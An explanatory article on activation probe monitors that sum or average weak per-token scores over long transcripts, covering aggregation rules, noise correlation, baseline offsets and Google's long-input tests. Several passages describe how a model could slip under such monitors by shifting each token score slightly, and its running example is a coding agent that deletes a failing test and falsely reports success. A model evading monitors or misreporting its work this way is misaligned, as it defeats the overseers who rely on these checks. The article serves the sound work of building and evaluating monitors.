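# Evading monitors that add up weak per-token signals over long transcripts

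## What is a monitor that adds up per-token signals?

An activation monitor checks a language model for signs of harm, such as deception or help with a cyberattack, by reading numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Many of these monitors score each token, a small piece of text, then combine the scores into one figure for the whole conversation and raise an alarm if that figure passes a limit. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both deployed monitors of this kind, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026).

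Developers use these monitors to catch users who ask for something dangerous, and to catch a model that deceives its user or sabotages its own work. In the second case, the monitor relies on numbers that come from the model it is checking. If the model could shift those numbers slightly, the monitor might never raise an alarm. How far anyone should trust a monitor in this case is an open question.

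### Tokens, activations and probes

Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A transcript is everything a model reads and writes in one conversation, or in one task it carries out with software tools. Transcripts range from a few dozen tokens to many thousands.

The model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates a result and adds it to a running list of numbers for that token. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation can depend only on its own token and those before it. The activation at the last word of a report may therefore contain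 information about something the model did a thousand tokens before.

A person looking at these numbers would learn nothing from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them "opaque to a human reader". A probe, which is a small classifier, turns them into a score for one property, such as deception. The commonest kind is the linear probe:

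score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding up the products. With an activation of only two numbers, h = (2, −1), weights w = (0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.2, the score is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A linear probe on one layer of Gaperon would consist of 4,097 numbers.

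Developers find w and b by running transcripts labelled harmful or harmless through the model and adjusting the probe until the harmful ones score high and the harmless ones low. The language model itself doesn't change. The choice of layer varies. After comparing candidates, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on sabotage and deception from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, fitted a separate w and b at each of six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model.

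The labels used to train a probe often apply to whole exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used such labels in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to train probes for Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. These labels don't mark the token at which the harm occurs, so the probe has to pick up whatever distinguishes harmful exchanges in general. A token score, the probe's output at a single token, is therefore better read as a weak hint about the transcript than as a finding about that token.

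### From token scores to an alarm

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until its tests pass. It deletes the failing test and then reports, "I fixed the bug and all the tests now pass". If each word is one token, a deception probe might produce the following invented scores, where positive values point towards deception.

| I | fixed | the | bug | and | all | the | tests | now | pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
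| −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

An aggregation rule turns this row into one transcript score. The ten scores add up to 3.0, so their mean is 0.3. Their maximum is 2.0, at "pass". The monitor raises an alarm if the transcript score is above a threshold. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.2 for the mean and 2.5 for the maximum, because harmless reports of the same kind rarely exceed those values. The agent's report then sets off a monitor that uses the mean but not one that uses the maximum, although both use the same probe on the same words.

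*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes this arrangement for Google's main model, where the probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version averages w · h over all tokens, adds b, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold.

A single token with a stray high score can push the maximum over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over neighbouring tokens during training. The mean can miss a short dangerous passage in a long input, because the many harmless tokens keep the average low. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, from an earlier Anthropic project, reports this problem. Various compromises between the two rules exist.

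Published probes can also differ in whether they combine activations before or after scoring. With a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same number as averaging the token scores, but the order can change the result when taking a maximum. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) presents probes that combine activations before scoring, so its "maximum" differs from the highest token score in the table above.

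Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a full-scale example. During the model's training, staff regularly sampled transcripts and tracked internal signals for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged a transcript if any signal's maximum over it reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection of transcripts. The signals came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, rather than from probes trained on labels, but staff turned them into alarms in the same way. One flagged transcript showed the model searching through files for information on how its task would be scored while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. Other transcripts were flagged only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in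 which a character mentioned it. Staff used another automated step to remove groups of these false alarms before reviewing the most worrying transcripts by hand.

### False alarms, detections and AUROC

Two percentages describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful transcripts that it flags. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every transcript has a detection rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily.

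Papers often report a single number instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice, including those that flag half of all harmless traffic.

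A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate, as McKenzie and colleagues found. Their probes looked for "high-stakes" conversations, those in which the model's output could have serious consequences in the real world. The mean AUROC was above 0.91 across test sets that differed considerably from the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model tried as a monitor detected 55%. The researchers concluded that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving extra weight to the low end. Someone assessing a monitor should likewise ask for its detection rate at a false-alarm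 rate that is acceptable for the service.

### Why developers read activations

The main reason to use a probe is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the service if that model is about as capable as the first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that even using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. A probe avoids nearly all of this cost because the monitored model already computes its activations to answer. The probe adds only one multiplication per number in the activation, and some addition. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the added cost, since the true figure depends on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at a factor of about a million compared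 with language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

Activations may also contain evidence that the visible text lacks. *SynthDeception* (2026), a FAR.AI article on training data for probes, reports that the organisation's probes outperformed monitors built on leading language models in two sabotage test environments, when those monitors had access only to the agent's actions. It also seems a good deal harder for a model to evade a probe, which would require controlling what its own activations encode, than to evade a text monitor by writing something innocent.

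### Three ways a score can fail to reflect harm

Telling whether it really is harder requires separating three causes of a misleading score: unfamiliar text, unusual wording by a user, and control by the model.

Probes can misclassify text unlike their training examples even when nobody is trying to evade them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones, and treated this as a central obstacle to using them in Gemini. A single word can also cause a misclassification. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to fetch a food delivery asked a question, and the probe classified it as high-stakes. The probe reversed its classification when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

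A user may also, by accident or on purpose, phrase a dangerous request in a way that scores low. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that humour, or the vocabulary of ethics in an unethical request, sometimes misled the probe. Determined attackers can also adjust their wording after each failure, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. In these cases the activations differ because the text differs, and the model processes its input as usual.

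A model might be able to change its activations without changing its words. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They chose a sentence that a monitor would flag, entered it as the model's reply at every turn of a conversation, and showed the model the monitor's score each time, with instructions to push the score up or down. Since the words were fixed, the model could change the score only by processing the sentence differently. Across eight open models and six monitors, no model learned to lower the score, though one could raise it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers describe the models as small, and each had to learn within a single conversation. They also cite earlier work in which finetuning (further training) did teach models to evade activation monitors.

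Anyone relying on a monitor to catch a deceptive model mainly needs to know whether the model is controlling the monitor's score. But errors on unfamiliar text or unusual wording can produce the same low score. Baldelli and colleagues faced a similar problem in their experiment, where internal measurements drifted for reasons unrelated to the feedback, such as the conversation growing longer at every turn. They therefore ran matching conversations in which the model saw random scores, and subtracted the drift. A developer who finds a harmful transcript with a low score needs a similar baseline, because they can't tell whether the model moved the score without knowing how much scores vary on their own.

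In a longer transcript, a smaller shift in each token score can matter. If the coding agent could lower each of its ten token scores by 0.15, the highest would drop only from 2.0 to 1.85, but the mean would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the alarm would not sound. Now suppose that deception raises each token score by 0.1 on average, while scores fluctuate by about 1 from token to token. The difference is too small to detect at any single token, but over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 1,000. If the fluctuations are independent, they largely cancel and leave a typical error of only about 100, so adding up the scores seems a very strong way to detect deception. But a model that could lower every token score by 0.1, a change also too small to detect at any single token, would remove the whole 1,000.

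## Why do many weak signals make a strong one, and when do they not?

Adding up 10,000 token scores looked like a powerful test in the last example because we assumed that the scores fluctuate independently and that every harmless transcript has the same average score. Real transcripts probably satisfy neither assumption. When the scores of neighbouring tokens depend on each other, a long transcript provides less evidence than its length suggests. Differences in average score between harmless transcripts are a worse problem, because they limit detection no matter how long the transcript is.

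### Adding independent scores

Let δ (delta) be the amount by which harm raises the average token score. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, which is the typical size of a random fluctuation at one token. Over n tokens, harm raises the sum of the scores by nδ. The noise in the sum grows more slowly, because high and low fluctuations partly cancel. When fluctuations are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The sum therefore has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing the shift by the noise gives:

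separation = nδ / (σ√n) = δ√n / σ

The separation is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts, measured in standard deviations of the transcript score. For transcripts of equal length, averaging the token scores instead of summing them doesn't change the separation, because dividing by the number of tokens, n, shrinks the difference and the standard deviation by the same factor.

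If we assume that transcript scores follow a bell curve, we can calculate a detection rate from the separation. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. As an invented example, take δ = 0.1 and σ = 1. With a single token, the separation is 0.1 and the monitor detects about 1.3% of harmful cases, hardly better than flagging 1% of transcripts at random. With 100 tokens, the separation is 1 and the detection rate is 9%. With 1,000 tokens, the separation is 3.2 and the detection rate is 80%. With 10,000 tokens, the separation is 10 and the monitor misses almost no harmful cases.

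Only the ratio δ/σ matters, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help. A better probe with twice the ratio needs only a quarter as many tokens to reach the same separation.

### When neighbouring scores move together

Token scores are unlikely to be independent, because information that the layers carry forward can affect many activations in a row. If one stray high score tends to be followed by another, the second adds little new evidence.

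Write ρ₁ (rho) for the correlation between the noise at adjacent tokens, ρ₂ for tokens two apart, and so on, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Positive correlations add to the variance of the sum, because the fluctuations no longer cancel so well. In a transcript much longer than the reach of these correlations, n tokens are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

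effective sample size = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Suppose the correlation between adjacent tokens is 0.9 and falls geometrically with distance, to 0.81 for tokens two apart and 0.73 for tokens three apart. The correlations then add up to 9, and the divisor is 19. For this pattern the formula simplifies to n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ), where ρ is the correlation between adjacent tokens. *Methods for Estimating Wet Bulb Globe Temperature From Remote and Low-Cost Data* applies the same correction to weather readings in Alabama, where the heat in one hour is strongly correlated with the heat in the next.

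The 10,000 tokens now provide only as much evidence as about 526 independent ones. The separation falls from 10 to 2.3 and the detection rate from nearly 100% to about 49%, although the AUROC is still about 0.95. Weighting the tokens differently would barely help, since the best possible weights would raise the effective number only to 527. But the separation still grows with the square root of the length, so a transcript 19 times as long would bring it back to 10.

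There seems to be no published figure for how strongly neighbouring token scores from a deception or harm probe correlate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) has the nearest measurement, from a detector that scores each token for hallucination, or made-up content. On text without hallucinations, the correlation between adjacent scores was 0.94, and the divisor in the formula above was about 22. With that divisor, 10,000 tokens would count as about 450 independent ones.

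Unlike an activation probe, this detector reads features of the text and the probabilities the model gave to its words. It also contains a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier tokens, so the detector itself may produce some of the smoothness. The figures still show why a developer needs to measure the correlation at many distances and not only between neighbours. If a correlation of 0.94 faded geometrically, the divisor would be 32 rather than 22.

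Itkin also found that such corrections can be far too pessimistic for short signals. The detector took about 11 tokens on average to catch the hallucinations it caught, a span over which the scores are still correlated. A formula for long runs of correlated scores predicted about 126. The effective sample size is therefore useful for judging harm that lasts through a long transcript, but not a short burst.

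Measurements of activations also suggest that dependence is strong. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct each token's activation in two language models from the activations before it. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Even 500 unrelated activations would account for some of that, because they span a good part of the available space. The correlations also changed with position in the text, so a single value of ρ may not describe a whole transcript.

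*Don't Ask* (2026) compared real probe scores at the header token that opens a response with the same probe's scores over the rest of that response. The two tended to rise and fall together, even after the average for each turn of the conversation was removed. In 23 of 32 combinations of model and concept, a probe's header score correlated more strongly with its own score on the content than with the scores of three other probes. Something therefore persists through a response. It may be the state the probe is meant to detect, in which case it is signal rather than noise.

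### An offset that more tokens cannot remove

When correlations between token scores fade with distance, later tokens still add new evidence. A baseline offset, which is a shift in all of a transcript's token scores unrelated to harm, doesn't fade. For example, a deception probe might score every token of a legal contract slightly high and every token of a recipe slightly low.

Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of this offset across transcripts, and assume that the tokens are otherwise independent. A transcript's mean score then has two sources of noise. The token noise contributes a variance of σ²/n, which shrinks as the transcript grows. The offset contributes τ², which stays the same. The separation becomes:

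separation = δ / √(τ² + σ²/n)

As n grows, the separation approaches δ/τ but never exceeds it. With an offset of τ = 0.1, the same size as the effect of harm, that limit is 1, and the monitor detects at most about 9% of harmful transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate, however long they are. The table compares detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, again with the illustrative values δ = 0.1 and σ = 1.

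| Tokens | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.9, fading | Offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 49% | 9.2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.2% |

At 1,000 tokens, the fading correlation weakens the monitor more than the offset does, but with enough text the monitor overcomes it. A developer who tested only on short transcripts could easily worry about the fading correlation when the offset is the bigger problem on long ones.

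The offset in this example would be hard to notice because it gives any two tokens of the same transcript a correlation of only about 0.01, however far apart they are. Neuroscientists have found the same limit. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* starts from the puzzle that an animal often detects a faint stimulus no better than one of its neurons does, even though pooling many neurons should cancel their noise. One answer is that the neurons share some of their noise, which pooling doesn't cancel.

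Language models seem to have offsets of this kind. Cagnetta and Acevedo (*Deep Latents, Long Memory*, 2026) measured how the similarity between activations changes with their distance apart in a text, using five open models. In the shallowest layers, the similarity disappeared within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it levelled off and stayed above zero across the whole text. When they shuffled the order of the tokens in one model, Gemma 2 2B, the plateau remained, so it didn't depend on which tokens were close together. It vanished when they subtracted each text's average activation.

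Cagnetta and Acevedo's measurements don't give a value for τ, because they cover whole activations, whereas a linear probe reads a single direction, along which the offset could be larger or smaller. Their texts also came from a very mixed collection, and conversations on one service may be more alike. Still, the plateau was larger in deeper layers, so the choice of layer may affect the size of the offset the probe picks up.

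A developer can estimate τ for a particular probe without any harmful examples. They take many harmless transcripts, compute the mean score over the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of each, and measure the standard deviation of the means across transcripts at each length. If scores are independent and σ = 1, the standard deviation should fall from 0.1 to about 0.03 and then to 0.01. If it levels off instead, the level it reaches is roughly τ.

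### What could remove an offset

More tokens from the same transcript can't remove the offset, because every token contains it. For example, either harm or the topic could have raised the mean score to 0.1, and more text would only make the estimate of that mean more precise.

Subtracting the transcript's own average, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did, would remove the offset, but it would also remove the signal if the harm runs through the whole transcript. It could work if the harm begins partway through, since the earlier part then serves as a baseline. Otherwise the baseline has to come from other transcripts.

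One option is to compare the transcript with matched controls, which are harmless transcripts with the same topic, format and length. Length matters because a monitor's scores can drift during a session. If topic and format account for three quarters of the variance of the offset, subtracting the average of many matched controls would halve τ from 0.1 to 0.05. The highest possible separation would double to 2, and the detection rate would rise from 9% to about 37%. With only one control per transcript, the rate would reach 18%, because the control has an offset of its own. A poorly matched single control can make detection worse by adding more variation than it removes.

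When more tokens don't help, averaging over many conversations on different topics still can, if the goal is to tell whether a model is deceptive in general rather than in one conversation. With independent offsets, 25 transcripts give a separation of up to 5, enough to detect over 99% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. This only works if the model behaves deceptively in all of them, because averaging would dilute the signal from one harmful conversation in 25.

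Neither method removes a shift that occurs only when the model does harm, because the harmless controls being subtracted don't contain that shift.

### Why evidence adds up

So far the monitor has added the scores. Whether another calculation would do better depends on what the developer knows. Suppose the developer knows exactly how likely any sequence of token scores is in a harmful transcript and in a harmless one. The monitor can then divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, and flag the transcript when this ratio exceeds a threshold. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate, a result now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

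A monitor's designer has to choose which sequences of scores will set off the alarm. Including a sequence raises the false-alarm rate by its probability in harmless transcripts and the detection rate by its probability in harmful ones. The designer gets the highest detection rate by first including the sequences with the highest ratio of probability in harmful transcripts to probability in harmless ones, and stopping when the false-alarm rate reaches the permitted limit.

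If tokens are independent, the likelihood ratio of the transcript is the product of the ratios at each token, so the monitor can add up their logarithms. The sum still works when scores depend on earlier ones, as *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) sets out, but each term must then compare how likely the new score is under the two hypotheses, given the earlier scores. A score that is predictable from the earlier ones under both hypotheses adds almost nothing.

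In the running example, where harm shifts a bell curve by δ without changing its width, the log-likelihood ratio of a token with score x is:

δx/σ² − δ²/(2σ²) = 0.1x − 0.005

The log-likelihood ratio for a token rises linearly with its score x. For transcripts of equal length, adding the raw scores therefore ranks them the same way as adding the log-likelihood ratios, and no other rule could do better. If noise varied between tokens, the ideal weights would vary too. With the same δ but twice the σ on computer code as on prose, a code token should get a quarter of the weight of a prose token.

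This expression averages 0.005 per token in harmful transcripts. This average is the KL divergence, the rate at which evidence for harm builds up. Over 10,000 independent tokens it adds up to 50, so the scores are typically e⁵⁰ times more likely in a harmful transcript than in a harmless one. With the correlation of 0.9, the average falls to about 0.00026 per token, or 2.6 over the whole transcript.

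If baseline offsets follow a bell curve and harm raises all token scores equally, the likelihood ratio depends only on the mean score. The lemma then implies that no aggregation rule can beat the 9% detection rate using these token scores. To do better, the monitor needs other information, such as the topic.

### When the distributions are only estimates

Nobody knows the true distributions of token scores, so a developer has to estimate them from examples. Small errors in these estimates matter because the monitor adds them up along with the evidence.

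One likely error is to treat correlated tokens as independent, which would make the monitor report overwhelming evidence when it had very little. Over 10,000 tokens, the formula above gives a harmless transcript an average total of −50. If the tokens were independent, the standard deviation would be 10, and about one harmless transcript in 3.5 million would score above zero. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 44, and about one in eight would.

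An error in the harmless average can be just as damaging. Suppose the developer estimates that harmless tokens average 0, but on a new kind of task they average 0.05. The expected log-likelihood ratio per token is then 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.005 = 0. The total scores of harmless transcripts no longer tend to fall as the transcripts get longer, and half of them are above zero at any length. With an average of 0.06, harmless transcripts look more harmful the longer they run.

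*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) analyzes a general version of this problem for independent observations. The error rates of a likelihood-ratio test shrink exponentially as observations accumulate if the test uses the correct distributions, but they can shrink more slowly if it uses wrong ones. In the worst case, the slowdown is proportional to the square root of the mismatch, measured as a divergence such as KL, so reducing a small mismatch to a hundredth of its size still leaves a tenth of the slowdown. The paper also considers an adversary who alters the observations within a similar divergence limit. The tests were more sensitive to wrong distributions than to this tampering, which suggests that a monitor's builder should worry about calibration even before evasion.

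In an example from Itkin, one hallucination detector modeled each of its 33 features as a separate bell curve, calculated log-likelihood ratios from those curves and kept a running total. It took about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination. A simple linear classifier that looked at one token at a time, without keeping a total, took about 31 at the same false-alarm rate. The bell curves described the features badly, so the total accumulated noise, and adding more features made the problem worse.

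Developers can train a classifier to output the log-likelihood ratio directly, without writing down the distributions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the usual training method gives this ratio plus a constant that depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. In practice, a detector can miss much of the evidence. Itkin's best detector gathered 0.78 units per token, although the features contained an estimated 3.5. Much of the difference between hallucinated and faithful text was in the features' spread rather than their averages, and a running total of a single score made little use of that spread.

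For an activation monitor, the harmless baseline is probably the easiest part to estimate well, because harmless transcripts are plentiful. But the developer needs many separate transcripts rather than a few long ones. With an offset of τ = 0.1, they need about 100 transcripts of each kind of task to estimate the average score for that kind to within 0.01, however long the transcripts are.

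## Which way of combining token scores works on long transcripts?

Adding up token scores is the best possible rule when harm raises every score by the same amount. But harm often occupies only a small part of a transcript, such as one dangerous request in a huge code base. Averaging over the whole transcript then dilutes the signal, while taking the highest single score picks up more chance peaks as the transcript grows. A compromise is to average scores over short windows and take the highest average. One rule of this kind did well in a Google test on inputs of nearly a million tokens.

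### The rules

The table applies six rules to the ten invented scores for the coding agent's report, "I fixed the bug and all the tests now pass". Here sₜ is the score at token t and n is the number of tokens.

| Rule | Formula | Transcript score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.30 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 2.00 |
| Last token | sₙ | 2.00 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | average of all sₜ, with weights proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) | 0.44 for φ = 5, 1.04 for φ = 1 |
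| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of T neighbouring scores | 1.20 for T = 3 |
| Exponential moving average with maximum | largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | 1.28 for α = 0.5 |

The last-token rule works only if the model's layers have carried the relevant information to the end of the text. The softmax-weighted mean gives high scores more weight, and its temperature φ (phi) controls how much more. A very large φ gives the plain mean, and a φ close to zero gives the maximum.

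The exponential moving average needs no window, because each new token shrinks the weight of all earlier ones. With α = 0.5, the weights halve at every step. This reduces independent fluctuations only as much as a plain average of three tokens would, so the rule behaves much like a maximum.

The remaining two rules, the attention probe and MultiMax, learn more than one direction, so they can't be calculated from a single row of scores. An attention probe has a vector q that determines how much each token counts and a vector v that determines its score:

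score = Σ exp(q · hₜ)(v · hₜ) / Σ exp(q · hₜ)

An example from McKenzie and colleagues shows how the two vectors work together. The word "jammer" scored strongly as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

MultiMax has several vectors, called heads. Each head finds its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these maxima:

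score = maxₜ(v₁ · yₜ) + maxₜ(v₂ · yₜ) + …

Here yₜ is the activation after a small neural network transforms it. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline, points out that a single salient token can trigger a head no matter how many irrelevant tokens surround it.

Several of these rules are recent. McKenzie and colleagues believed they were the first to use the softmax-weighted mean and the maximum of rolling means for activation probes. Kramár and colleagues credit the exponential moving average to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, and introduced MultiMax themselves. They also combined two existing ideas in a rolling-means attention probe, which takes the highest attention-weighted average over any window of ten tokens.

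All of these rules can run while the model is still writing, without storing old activations. Kramár and colleagues showed that even the attention probe, whose weights depend on every token, needs to store only two numbers per head: the current average and the logarithm of the total weight so far. Each new token moves the average towards its own score in proportion to its share of the total weight. That share tends to shrink as the transcript grows, so a harmful passage late in a long transcript moves the average less than the same passage in a short one.

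### Dilution and chance peaks

Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens raises each token's score by 3, and scores otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In a transcript of n tokens, the passage raises the sum by 300, while the sum's standard deviation is √n. The passage therefore shifts both the sum and the mean by 300/√n standard deviations. At 10,000 tokens the shift is 3 standard deviations, and a monitor using the mean detects 75% of such transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate. At 900,000 tokens the shift is 0.32, and the monitor detects about 2%. Extra text improves detection by the mean only if the harmful content continues through it.

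The maximum has the opposite weakness, because at a fixed threshold it gives more false alarms on longer transcripts. With 100 independent harmless scores, a threshold of 3.72 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A transcript of 10,000 tokens contains 100 stretches of 100 tokens, each with a 99% chance of staying below the threshold. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the monitor would flag 63% of harmless transcripts of this length.

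A developer can correct this by raising the threshold with length. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the threshold must be 4.75 at 10,000 tokens and 5.61 at a million. Because this increase is small, the maximum works much better than the mean on long transcripts if the harm produces a high enough peak.

Repeated attempts at the same task also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts and 64% over twenty. In Gao's experiment, an agent made ten attempts at each task after reading a malicious instruction. A monitor based on mean activations ranked the attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But when Gao set its threshold to allow false alarms on only 5% of tasks across all ten attempts, it flagged none of the 38 tasks on which the agent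 did something unsafe.

The next table compares three rules on a transcript of 10,000 tokens, again with independent scores, a standard deviation of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The figures for the rolling mean are approximate.

| Where the harm appears | Mean | Maximum | Highest 100-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, raised by 7 | 1.2% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 100 neighbouring tokens, raised by 1 | 9% | 1.9% | over 99.9% |
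| All 10,000 tokens, raised by 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.6% | 32% |

Each rule detects almost every case of one kind and few cases of the others. The rolling mean does well in the middle row because its window is as long as the passage. In practice, a developer won't know the passage's length.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the two simpler approaches, adding up squared values and taking the largest value, on many noisy measurements of which only some contain a signal. With p measurements, the sum is close to the best possible test when at least about √p of them contain the signal, and the maximum is when at most about the fourth root of p do. For 10,000 token scores, these limits are roughly 100 tokens and 10 tokens.

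Between the limits, neither test is ideal. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend higher criticism, which checks at many thresholds whether more scores exceed the threshold than chance would explain. The limits are only a rough guide for a monitor, because the theory describes what happens as p becomes very large.

The theory also ignores the order of the measurements, and harmful tokens are often next to each other. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) describes what a monitor could gain from checking windows of every length, with a stricter threshold for short windows. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, a passage of l tokens, each raised by μ (mu), is reliably detectable if

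μ²l > 2 ln(en/l)

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.72. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, a passage of 10 tokens needs a rise of about 1.26 per token, while a passage of 1,000 needs only 0.08. The thresholds from this theory are valid only for noise that follows a bell curve. If extreme values are even slightly more common, the false-alarm rate is no longer under control, so a developer would do better to set thresholds from harmless transcripts of the right length.

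### Google's test on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested most of these rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. They also used that set to choose each probe's threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

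All the validation prompts were short, but some of the test prompts were extremely long. To make the long harmless prompts, the researchers added whole code repositories to users' coding requests, which brought the average length to over 900,000 tokens. To make the long attacks, they inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. After they removed attacks whose request also appeared in the training data, 436 long attacks were available. A difference of one or two percentage points between probes therefore reflects only a few prompts.

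| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Linear, exponential moving average with maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Rolling-means attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
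| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |

The linear mean probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones, as expected from dilution. The attention probe can learn which tokens to ignore, but it failed in nearly the same way. To see why, suppose the probe gives a harmful token e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a harmless one. A single harmful token then has 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues at one point say the attention probe flags too much on long inputs, but in their results it flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most attacks.

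The rules based on a maximum had the opposite problem. Extra heads can make it worse, because each one adds chance peaks to the total. If a head's scores on harmless text were independent and followed a bell curve, its expected maximum would rise from 3.2 standard deviations above the mean over 1,000 tokens to 4.9 over a million. With 20 such heads, the total would rise by about 32, although it typically varies by only 1.6 between harmless prompts of 1,000 tokens. Real heads clearly do better than this, since the smaller MultiMax probe flagged only 7.76% of harmless long prompts. But a threshold chosen on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

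The choice of threshold causes some of these false alarms. In a second analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight, which led to stricter thresholds. The 20-head MultiMax probe then flagged 23.40% of the harmless long prompts instead of 82.14%, and still missed under 1% of the long attacks. The exponential moving average flagged 4.19% of the harmless long prompts and missed 4.76% of the long attacks. But it still flagged 67.21% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, so it was poor at separating attacks from legitimate discussion of the same subject. The selected probe flagged only 0.37% of the harmless long prompts, but it missed 9.96% of the long attacks, more than before.

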